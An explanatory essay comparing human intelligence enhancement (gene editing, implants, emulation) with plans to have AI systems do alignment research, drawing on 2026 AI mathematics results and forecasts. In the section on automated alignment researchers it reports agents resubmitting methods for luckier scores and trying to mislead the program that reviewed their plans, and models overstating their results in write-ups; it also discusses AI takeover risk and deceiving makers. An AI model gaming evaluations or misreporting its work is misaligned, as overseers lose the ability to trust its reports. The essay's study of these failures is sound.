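Gene editing would change gene variants in an adult's existing brain cells. Viruses or tiny droplets of fat would carry the editing tools into the brain, and the tools would have to make hundreds of different changes in billions of cells. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen gives 2 or 3 standard deviations as an optimistic upper limit on the gain in intelligence. Many of the relevant genes act in childhood, the treatment would miss some cells, and the tools can damage DNA.

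Scientists have edited single genes in the brains of adult mice. In 2025 a team from the Broad Institute in Massachusetts used base editing on mice infected with a fatal prion disease. The treatment changed about 37% of the copies of one gene in the brain, and the mice lived 52% longer. Turning off a harmful gene in a third of cells can help a lot against a disease, but editing at that rate would be less effective for enhancement. Suppose 250 edits would add 50 IQ points if every cell received all of them. If each edit reached 37% of its targets, the gain would be about 18 points, and less if some of the genes affect the brain only during development. Neighbouring neurons would also carry different combinations of edits, and nobody knows how well such a brain would function.

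Very able people would not run out of variants to change. In the earlier example with 10,000 variants, someone whose genes put them 4 SD above average would still carry about 9,700 unfavourable copies. So if adult editing ever reached Benson-Tilsen's ceiling, it might be the quickest way to produce a few people at +6 or +7 SD.

### Implants and transplants

About half of the human brain is white matter, the insulated fibres that connect distant regions, compared with about a tenth in rodents. These fibres use a lot of energy and space, so Benson-Tilsen infers that long-distance communication matters a great deal for intelligence. Surgeons might add more connections by placing electrodes in several regions and wiring the electrodes together. He sees less promise in linking a brain to a computer, because no programmer knows what the computer should do with the signals to help someone think,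 whereas neurons can already organise themselves around other neurons.

Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks a major effect would probably need more than a million. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace a hundredfold increase would take nearly 50 years. Well-funded companies may go faster, but today's electrodes kill more neurons than they record, so surgeons could not simply insert a hundred times as many. Electrodes also carry signals one way, while natural connections adjust through signals in both directions, which may be important for learning.

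Implants have improved memory in a few patients. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, while people with epilepsy memorised pictures. When the researchers later played similar patterns back through the electrodes, the patients' recall improved by about 35%. A small number of electrodes can therefore help with a specific task, but remembering pictures is very different from having new ideas. Many people with epilepsy also have memory problems already, so the result may not apply to healthy adults.

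A link between two people's brains might need only about a hundredth as many connections as a link within one brain, which is close to what implants can already provide. Benson-Tilsen thinks this alone makes it worth trying. Two linked people might keep more considerations in mind at once than either could alone, which would help with ideas that people cannot find in pieces. But nobody knows whether two brains would learn to work together like this. In a 2019 experiment called BrainNet, two people used brain signals to tell a third, who could not see where a block had to go in a computer game, whether to rotate it. The third person was right 81% of the time, but each message was only a yes or a no, and the players would have done better by talking.

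Surgeons could also add neurons. Benson-Tilsen has in mind more than 100 million, which is less than 1% of the neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. In a 2025 trial for Parkinson's disease, surgeons gave 12 patients up to about 5 million cells each, and the cells survived and caused no serious side effects. In 2023 a team at the University of Pennsylvania put lumps of human brain tissue into the injured visual cortex of adult rats, and within three months some of the new neurons responded to flashes of light.

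The closest result to enhancement came in 2013, when researchers at the University of Rochester put human glial cells, which support neurons, into newborn mice. As adults, these mice learned mazes and other tasks faster than mice given mouse glial cells. This is encouraging, but human glia are larger and more complex than mouse glia, and there is no obvious species that could supply better cells for humans. The mice also received the cells before their brains had developed. In an adult, the arrangement of new neurons may matter as much as their number, and extra neurons would help little if the limit on thought is communication between brain regions.

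### Whole brain emulation

Emulation would run a person's brain as software on a computer. Engineers could then copy it, inspect every part, and test a change on one copy while leaving another unchanged. They could also run it faster. At ten times human speed, the figure in Wei Dai's plan to emulate von Neumann, 30 years of research would take three.

Biologists are a very long way from scanning a human brain in enough detail to emulate it. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. Engineers would also need to know what happens inside neurons. Scientists partly understand the events that take less than a second, but Benson-Tilsen writes that nobody knows much about those that take longer than about five seconds, and that thinking depends on them. Testing a whole emulation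 would be extremely expensive, and it is hard to tell whether a part works correctly without a complete one.

He expects emulation to take longer than genetic methods and considers it very dangerous. Engineers might learn enough about the cortex to build a powerful AI before they could copy anyone faithfully, and that AI's size would not be limited by a skull. Yudkowsky gave a similar warning in 2008. Even a finished emulation might not keep the original person's values, because the deeper parts of the brain that shape motives contain more varied structures and are harder to model. Engineers would probably fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work. The result could reason like the original person but want different things, which would remove the main advantage of starting with humans.

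MIRI nevertheless used emulation as its example of cognitive enhancement in 2024, and Soares thought officials could oversee it more easily than AI. The two views are compatible if a government halts AI development first and keeps emulation research under the same controls. Without such controls, a company could use what the emulation researchers had learned to build an AI.

### Would adult methods be any faster?

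Benson-Tilsen says he would work on adult methods if he thought a strong one could arrive within a couple of decades. He doubts this mainly because of a lack of data. Billions of people already show which genetic variants go with higher intelligence, but nobody has a comparable record of the effects of altering an adult brain. A researcher who tries a treatment on one volunteer may wait a year to learn one thing. The volunteer may also need years to develop the new ways of thinking that the treatment makes possible, so a good treatment could look like a failure at first.

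Adult enhancement has to be tested on human volunteers, because researchers can use mice to check that a treatment is safe but not whether it would make a person better at research. The remaining problems in genetic enhancement, by contrast, mostly concern stem cells, which scientists can study quickly in dishes and animals. Benson-Tilsen adds that parents, clinics and investors already want healthier children, and that the same technology could raise intelligence. He sees no market of that size for operations on healthy adult brains. He expects adult enhancement to require decades of experiments because it has no clear method and little money behind it.

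The length of such a series depends on how many of the experiments researchers can run at once. If finding a good method took ten experiments of two years each, running them one after another would take 20 years, at least as long as raising a child. Ten teams could finish in two years if the experiments tested separate ideas, but extra teams would not help if each experiment depended on the result of the last. Benson-Tilsen accepts that parallel research could save time. He would probably leave genetics to join a project to enhance adults if there were one on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with the scientists, equipment and volunteers to run several lines of research at once.

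Some of his other reasons have good replies. He argues that genetic methods probably don't need a full test on people, because natural genetic variation already provides the evidence. That is reasonable for gains within the normal range, but the first children beyond it would be experimental, and their results would take more than a decade. If an adult trial failed, researchers could find out much sooner and try something else. A large gain would also be easy to see, since a rise in IQ from 110 to 140 is far more than practice on a test can explain.

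Progress in AI may favour adult methods as well. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that carefully targeted AI could speed up the biotechnology. If it cut every method's development time to five years, an adult method would be ready then, while enhanced children would still need another 20 years to grow up. But genetic enhancement has a known route with some steps missing, whereas nobody can yet describe a complete route to a large gain in adults. Adult methods are riskier, but only they could produce results in the 2030s.

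### How long enhancement would take

The full set of genetic methods may need 15 to 30 years before wide use. The children would then take at least 20 years to grow up, and more time to solve alignment. A critic of the plan puts the total at roughly 40 to 50 years, so the solution would arrive around 2070.

Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful, describing the technology as already fairly close to being technically feasible. He allows 15 to 20 years for childhood. If "fairly close" means ten years, the first highly enhanced people would begin work 25 to 30 years from now, in the 2050s. Yudkowsky and Soares allow further years or decades for them to make discoveries, so the total could reach 40 years even on Benson-Tilsen's more hopeful estimate.

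### The measured pace of AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of how fast they are improving. It records how long skilled professionals take to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works on it. A model with a two-hour horizon also can't do everything an employee does in two hours, because the tasks are self-contained and the professionals come to them without the background knowledge an employee would have.

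The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a working year, or 2,000 hours, in less than two years.

These figures are for tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse when METR gave them tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment may need this kind of judgement most, but a system could become dangerous without it.

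Ordinary work is harder for AI than METR's tasks. In Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), company data imply that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on benchmarks would put those task lengths 33 and 41 times higher. They are shorter than METR's 27 hours partly because they are for 80% success instead of 50%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents therefore probably succeed half the time on real tasks that would take a person a little under three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure.

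In comparing AI progress with a child's upbringing, the rate of growth matters more than the present level. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they completed 35% of tasks twice that long, so the horizon on real work had more than doubled in seven months. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach a working year in about five and a half years. Naam argues that growth has been much slower than forecasters expected, at least at the 80% standard. But growth would have to slow to about one doubling every two years for a child conceived today to turn 20 before the horizon reached a working year.

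A system that can do a year's work on a well-defined task is not necessarily a superintelligence, so forecasters still have to judge how much further AI must go to become one. Many changed their forecasts after another METR report in early November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI was advancing there about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so few outsiders can judge how convincing it is.

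Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's middle estimate had been about 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of this happening in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Forecasts that move by three years after one report are not very reliable, but both forecasts here put the critical period decades before an enhanced child could help.

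Benson-Tilsen grants that enhanced children would come too late if AI capable of taking over the world arrived within 15 years, but he thinks it is a mistake to be more than 80% sure that it will. In his view, today's systems are skilled mainly where people have left plenty of examples to copy. They still need far more examples than a person does to learn something new, and he thinks they are much worse than people at forming good new concepts. The AI-written proofs of 2026 are an obvious test of that last claim. He also argues that a lack of programming never held up the most important AI research, so AI that writes code will not speed it up much. One reader of the *FAQ* takes a middle view, expecting that AI systems will soon build their own successors without human help but will learn new skills slowly, and may take many years to discover how to improve quickly. Human researchers would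 then have longer than the recent trend suggests, although the same reader expects huge computing budgets to add to the danger.

### What ten years are worth

Even someone who expects enhancement to come too late can have a reason to speed it up, because it might not. Benson-Tilsen shows this with a simple model. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is *h* in each year that the world has survived so far. The chance of surviving *n* years is then (1 − *h*)^*n*. If a solution arrives at year 40 instead of year 50, it removes the risk from the ten years in between, which is

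(1 − *h*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *h*)⁵⁰

He calculates the result for 5% and 10%. The table adds a lower and a higher rate, and shows what happens if the solution comes 15 years sooner in both cases.

| Chance of catastrophe each year | Chance of surviving to year 40 | Risk removed: year 40 instead of 50 | Risk removed: year 25 instead of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 8 points | 11 points |
| 5% | 13% | 5 points | 11 points |
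| 10% | 1.5% | 1 point | 5 points |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.01 points | 0.3 points |

If the risk of the world ending is 5% a year, solving alignment a decade sooner would be one of the most valuable things anybody could do, but at 20% a year it would be nearly worthless, because the world would almost certainly end before it could benefit.

The model generously assumes that the annual risk stays the same, that the solution is certain to work, and that it ends the danger as soon as it arrives. Benson-Tilsen's version also counts every arrival of powerful AI as a catastrophe. If only half were, the benefit would be half as large. If the plan had a one in three chance of working, the 5 points would fall to less than 2. Ten years is also a lot of time for a small field to save. At an annual risk of 5%, a solution at year 40 instead of year 41 lowers the risk by about 0.6 points.

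On the other hand, nobody knows the annual risk, and this uncertainty raises the expected benefit. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is 20% a year and a 20% chance that it is 2%. Speeding up the solution by ten years would then reduce the total risk by about 1.6 percentage points on average, with almost all of the reduction coming from the 2% case. If the risk were instead a steady 16.4% a year, the weighted average of the two rates, the reduction would be only about 0.06 points. Someone who expects AI very soon can therefore still think enhancement deserves some money, unless they are nearly certain of that timing.

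This argument supports a small enhancement programme better than it supports moving everyone into one. Benson-Tilsen asks whether a person would rather be the 3,000th to work on AI safety, the 300th to work on regulation or the third to work on speeding up enhancement. Mowshowitz similarly thinks a plan is bad if it presumes more time than the world may have, but also if it presumes that everything will be decided in 2027 and has no fallback. Within a set of plans, enhancement is the one that would help if AI progress is slow, or if governments slow it down.

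### Why the plan needs a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt AI development first rather than rely on luck to provide enough time. On If Anyone Builds It, they add that a halt would still be needed even if AI tools helped deliver the medical technology early. The enhanced researchers would still have to do their work, and AI companies would keep building more powerful systems in the meantime.

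Greater ability might not let the enhanced people win that race. Suppose a safe superintelligence takes 15 years of work at the ordinary pace and an unsafe one takes three. Researchers who worked three times as fast would need five years and would finish two years too late. The AI companies could also hire some of the enhanced people or use their published discoveries. If the safe project does take much longer, enhancement helps only if somebody stops the unsafe one.

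The halt would have to be very durable. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 45% chance of lasting 40 years. For an 80% chance, the yearly risk would have to be below about 0.6%. The record of international agreements gives little reason to expect such durability. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, and the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for well over a decade afterwards. Enforcement would also get harder if computers kept improving. If the computing power needed to build a dangerous system halved every two years, inspectors would have to look for projects using a thousandth of the computing power after 20 years and a millionth after 40. The halt would therefore probably need to restrict chips and published research as well as the largest training runs.

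Those difficulties are also a reason to look for something that would make the halt unnecessary. Benson-Tilsen compares a pause with no longer-term plan to bailing out a leaking boat without mending the hull. If the world has only one lasting solution, he argues, getting it a year sooner is worth as much as making the halt last a year longer. It could be worth more, because each extra year of enforcement would probably be harder than the last. He therefore thinks work on the solution should start now rather than after governments have agreed to stop.

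However, people who want a halt could wait for better ways to inspect AI systems, or for ordinary alignment research to mature, rather than for enhancement. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano called in November 2026 for a pause until alignment and security are much better, after predicting that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. If today's researchers could make those improvements, a pause of several years might be enough. Genetic enhancement would need a pause of 25 to 50 years, which a government that agreed to the shorter one might well refuse.

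## Could AI systems find the missing ideas first?

AI companies expect AI systems to do much of the alignment research, and do not plan to wait for smarter people. The best-known version of this plan dates from July 2023, when Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced that OpenAI would devote a fifth of the computing power it then had to building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Both left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved their team, but Anthropic and others have continued to pursue the idea.

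Researchers would start with a system weak enough for them to check its work and correct its faults. That system would help them align a slightly more capable successor, which would help with the next one, until the systems doing the research were far better at it than people. Nobody would have to know in advance how to align a superintelligence, only how to align the next system. Capable help would also be available when it was needed, because the progress that makes alignment urgent also makes AI systems better at research.

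On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that researchers plan to have AI solve alignment because they do not feel up to the problem themselves. They object that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be smart enough to be dangerous. Developers would have to trust it before they had the solution that could justify their trust. They also see no way to train an AI to be good at alignment alone, because training needs some source of right answers. Nor do they see a way to tell whether the AI's proposal was safe.

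Checking an AI's research is still difficult even if the AI has no bad intentions. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor AI reviewers notice. They set aside sabotage by AI systems, and also the possibility that the systems find no solution, because people would then at least know that they had failed. They argue that alignment depends on many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success, and that people supervise such tasks badly.

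The risk of such errors would grow with each handover. If each generation had a 95% chance of aligning the next without a serious hidden error, all ten handovers in a series of ten would succeed only about 60% of the time. Extra AI reviewers might not improve those odds much, because copies of one model will tend to miss the same things.

### The mathematics of 2026

A recent result in mathematics shows that AI systems can find ideas that had escaped the best human experts. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the other whole numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams,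 2026), the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

Many other problems were solved in the same period. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 through 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. During those six months, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems.

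Experts did not expect AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in August, Claude improved a long-standing result about how many of the relevant numbers satisfy the hypothesis. TechSpot quoted the Fields Medallist James Maynard, who saw "no pathway" from those methods to the hypothesis itself. He may well have been right about the methods, but a proof arrived three months later. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that in October Terence Tao thought people and AI might prove it by 2050. If the best mathematicians can misjudge by decades how far away a proof is, alignment researchers' sense that their own problem is far from solved may not be very reliable either.

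These results support the general form of the enhancement plan's first assumption better than any study of gifted children does. Very able people had worked on some of these problems for generations, and applying more cognitive power of some kind still revealed what they had missed.

The results also suggest that people can often understand such ideas afterwards, which would let them check an enhanced person's work. The Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who trusted the computer's check of the Riemann proof but did not yet understand it. Others soon shortened the proof to 76,000 lines. By December, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, some Fields Medallists were starting to follow the argument.

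Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an AI able to solve alignment must be dangerous looks somewhat weaker after 2026, when AI systems solved problems that had defeated the best humans and remained under their makers' control. But a system can excel at number theory without knowing anything about its own training or the people supervising it. Alignment research is less self-contained, since a system that worked out every way an AI could deceive its makers would also have learned how to deceive its own.

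### Better thinking or more of it?

For the enhancement plan, it matters whether these proofs came from better thinking or from more thinkers, because genetic changes might make a person think better but could not turn one person into 10,000.

OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, relied heavily on using many AI agents. About 10,000 of them worked for 88 hours, equal to about a century of nonstop work by one agent.

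In its next release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by one unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the average result took only about three hours of ordinary computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. A team of thousands therefore can't have worked on each problem. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *New Math from OpenAI*, adds that the model usually got a single prompt telling it to produce a full solution even if the problem was open.

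Quantity still helped in another way, because OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and reported solutions or progress on 9% of them. Some may have been easier than anyone realised. Spending three hours on each of the 4,000 would take a person six working years, and nobody knows enough about every branch of mathematics to try.

In the spring, OpenAI announced that a new model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* points out that a mathematician then got the same result from a model already on sale. The essay argues that without such comparisons, a success may reflect a wide search or better prompts rather than a smarter model. This is a good objection to treating the announcement as proof of a leap in ability, but it is less damaging to the premise that AI can find ideas experts have missed,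 because the older model could find the result too. The mathematician also knew by then that an answer existed, which makes any search easier.

AI models also know far more mathematics than any person. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a note from the mathematician Roman Sauer, one of whose favourite tricks is to replace one kind of geometrical object with another from a distant field. He found this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called both solutions deeply creative. In the earlier invented example, a thinker who had each needed consideration in mind with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5 was worth 12,000 ordinary thinkers on an idea with 20 parts. Reading everything is one way to raise that probability from 0.5 to 0.8. An enhanced person might learn more from each book, but would still only have time to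 read a tiny share of them.

Some results look more like better thinking than faster thinking. In November Claude proved Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 claim about the limits of efficient computation, and wrote a 70-page paper explaining the proof. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, the computer scientist Amnon Shashua says that no human mathematician would have thought of using the tools Claude chose. Nobody can test that claim, and Shashua has a reason to be impressed because he runs an AI company that also works on open problems. Still, he is describing a proof that people would have missed, not one they would have found more slowly.

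So better thinking, wide knowledge and sheer numbers probably all contributed, but nobody has measured how much each one mattered. Researchers could train one model on a single branch of mathematics and another on all of it, then give both the same problems and the same computing time. If the narrow model found most of the same proofs, wide knowledge would matter less than it seems to, and the results would be more encouraging for enhancement.

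The Riemann proof is harder to interpret because of Alpöge's part in it. He had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. HotAir's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026) reprints his account, in which he decided that he and Claude should try to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting. He then found the corresponding setting for the real problem, and from there Claude went far ahead of him. Alpöge is one of the best young mathematicians in the world, and his choice of direction may have been the most valuable step.

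### Do AI systems mostly reuse human thought?

Benson-Tilsen thinks AI systems are skilled mainly where they have human examples to copy. In his *FAQ*, he explains this with psychologists' distinction between fluid intelligence, the ability to work out something new, and crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill left by earlier thinking. He thinks AI systems have copied a great deal of crystallized intelligence from people but have little fluid intelligence. He grants that other things have helped, such as trial-and-error training and fast, cheap computers, but he thinks copying explains most of the rise in AI's abilities.

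Some mathematical results fit his view. One of OpenAI's October papers proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that many mathematicians had thought out of reach. Leech and colleagues quote an assessment of its originality as "nothing much", and the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. Sauer had also devised his trick before the model used it.

But human mathematicians work like this too. Sauer made his remark about the trick while repeating a common saying in the field, that each mathematician has only a few tricks and applies them again and again. If recombining known methods can prove theorems that nobody could prove before, it is much more powerful than the word "copying" suggests. Aaronson (2026) goes further in *The Mathocalypse*. He writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 sets of results, and expects mathematicians to use those ideas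 in many ways once they understand them.

Another objection to Benson-Tilsen is that developers can train a model on mathematics without giving it human examples to copy. The model tries many arguments, a computer checks them, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. A model that learns this way can in principle become better than every mathematician whose work it has read. Most AI results also involve more than finding an exception to a rule, which would take less understanding than a general proof. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that such counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

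Benson-Tilsen's claim therefore looks too strong for mathematics, but he can still defend a narrower version. The model did not have to formulate the Riemann hypothesis, because Riemann had done so in 1859, and people had spent centuries developing the concepts behind it. Alignment researchers still lack agreed concepts, and someone may need to invent them before there is anything to prove. A better test of his view would be whether mathematicians start to use new definitions and questions that came from AI.

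### What a checker can and cannot do

When OpenAI's model proved the weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, it wrote a 199-page paper that hardly anyone could check quickly. But it also produced a version in Lean, in which the statement of the theorem takes up nine lines. A mathematician can read those lines to make sure they describe the right theorem, and a computer can check the rest. The computer will reject a false step whether the author was honest, careless or trying to deceive.

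A person still has to read the nine lines. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where volunteers set their AI agents to work on open problems over Thanksgiving. Lean checked the answers. In some cases, somebody had mistranslated the question, and the agent had produced a valid proof of the wrong statement. The site now lists those cases separately.

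Alignment researchers have no equivalent of the nine lines, because nobody has stated exactly what they would have to prove. They can prove things about simplified models of an AI, and systems like Claude could now help a great deal with that. But someone has to judge whether the simplified model leaves out what makes the real system dangerous, which a proof checker cannot do.

Scientists outside mathematics often can't check their ideas quickly. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, Patel recalls that Copernicus's theory, with its circular orbits, predicted the planets less accurately than the old Earth-centred theory. A machine that scored theories by their predictions would have rejected the better idea, which became more accurate only with Kepler's work decades later. If a correct alignment theory also performed worse at first, a company that chose methods by their test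 scores would drop it.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

The best evidence that AI can do useful alignment research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They picked ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers can already measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each one, they set five AI agents to work on a small model that anyone can download.

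The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, began by reading a survey of earlier research. Each then proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read one another's results and try again, for up to 48 hours. They could not have the small model imitate a more capable one. A method also failed if it made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

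The agents reduced all ten problems. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Human researchers, 28 in all with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, supplied 30 ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960 in model fees, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

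The comparison favors the AI, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers had no chance to see how their ideas performed and improve them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. In another part of the study, the team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. More surprisingly, the human ideas made no difference. At least on this kind of problem, the agents did not need an experienced researcher to suggest a direction.

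The agents mostly stayed close to known ideas, though. In the work on sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one known approach. When the team accepted only methods that an AI judge considered new, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100, well above the 36 for human ideas. That method did worse in a broader test of behaviour than the one that won without the novelty requirement, but the equivalent method for power seeking did much better. So the agents can be more original when required to be, and the more original methods sometimes work better.

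A monitoring program also found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. Usually the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases it had tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of these attempts produced a winning method. But the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, and the team warns that a system more intent on high scores might tamper with the evaluation itself.

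Chen and colleagues also tried an approach closer to the companies' plan, using one model to align a slightly more capable one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training examples on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, raised the model's combined safety score to 65%. The released version scored 72% after all of Anthropic's own alignment training.

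All this is impressive progress on faults that somebody already knows how to measure, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about faults that appear only in a system too powerful to correct. The agents had several tests to improve against in every case, and Chen and colleagues say that without such tests the agents would have nothing to work on. The researchers also expect the work to slow down as failures start to appear only over days of activity, because each experiment would then take far longer than 30 minutes.

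### Judging ideas and inventing methods

If researchers cannot measure whether an idea works, someone has to judge it, and AI systems are much worse at judging ideas. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would average 50% and do at least as well as the best model about 4% of the time. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it, even though models had improved greatly at mathematics in the meantime.

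Weak judgement would waste much of the benefit of AI systems producing ideas easily. Suppose a laboratory runs a knockout contest in which a judge compares proposals in pairs and sends the better-looking one to the next round. If the judge is equally accurate in every round, the best proposal wins with these probabilities.

| Judge's accuracy on each pair | 16 proposals | 64 proposals | 1,024 proposals |
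|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 6% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 60% (best model) | 13% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 77% (humans) | 35% | 21% | 7% |
| 95% | 81% | 74% | 60% |

These figures are too pessimistic, because real judges would do better when one proposal was clearly worse. But the figures still show why producing more ideas is a poor substitute for judging them well. The human figure is low too, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that today's researchers cannot recognise a solution. Someone could test their hope for enhancement by giving the same pairs to people of different ability and seeing whether the most able did much better than 77%. However, the labels are experts' opinions, and nobody knows whether the experts picked the proposals that would have helped.

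Being able to measure success is not always enough either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars running experiments and measuring the gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models came closer to matching the human method, but they already knew about it.

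The time and money needed to check an idea may explain part of this difference. A proof checker can reject a false step almost at once, and the agents in Chen and colleagues' study could try a new method every half hour or so. Experiments with larger models are slower and more expensive, so researchers again need judgement to guess which ones are worth trying.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR found the same pattern when it gave models tasks that call for judgement. This gap is awkward for the plan to automate alignment, because AI may speed up capabilities research, which has more checkable tasks, before it speeds up the parts of alignment that nobody can score.

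Supporters of automation could reply that people should turn more of alignment into measurable tasks and leave the rest of the work to AI. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, AI systems search for methods that pass them, and people refine the best ones. This might achieve a great deal, but the remaining difficulty would then lie mostly in choosing tests that are still informative for a superintelligence, and that may be the step that needs the missing idea. Enhanced people would be most useful for choosing these tests, if enhancement improves judgement as well as problem solving.

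### Combining people and AI

The two plans can be combined, most simply by people using AI to think better now, with no surgery or genetic engineering. The mathematician Michael Freedman (2026), in *Mathematicians*, advises colleagues to let AI systems teach them everything known about a problem and to push the systems until they get stuck. He says people should then concentrate on the hardest problems and invent variants that might serve as stepping stones. He says mathematicians are already studying harder than they have since school.

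This could help alignment researchers more than stimulants do. In the earlier example, suppose working with an AI raised an ordinary thinker's chance of having each consideration in mind from 0.5 to 0.6. For an idea that needs 20 considerations at once, the chance of success on each attempt would rise about 38-fold. But the AI can remind people only of considerations it can bring up itself. It may also make its users think more alike.

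AI could also speed up the biology behind enhancement, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, though probably less than it could speed up mathematics. Defector's essay argues that the more a science depends on experiments, the harder it will be for AI to take over. Biologists have to wait for cells to divide and animals to grow. If a genetic method needed ten years of work, and three of those years were thinking that AI could do ten times faster, the method would take 7.3 years. The first enhanced people would then turn 20 after about 27 years instead of 30.

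Wei Dai would prefer to pause AI and enhance human intelligence first. The enhanced people would then work out how to tell good philosophy from bad and solve the other problems of AI safety. Having learned how to check an AI's thinking, they could hand the remaining philosophical questions to a superintelligence or decide on something else.

Someone asked Dai how he would spend $1 billion on AI labour at the critical time if there were no pause in AI development. He said it would depend on what the AI was like, but he would especially want strategic advice. He thinks people are terrible at strategy, and that companies will train AI mainly for practical tasks and may neglect strategy. He would start by asking the AI what else he should ask it and what else he should do with the money.

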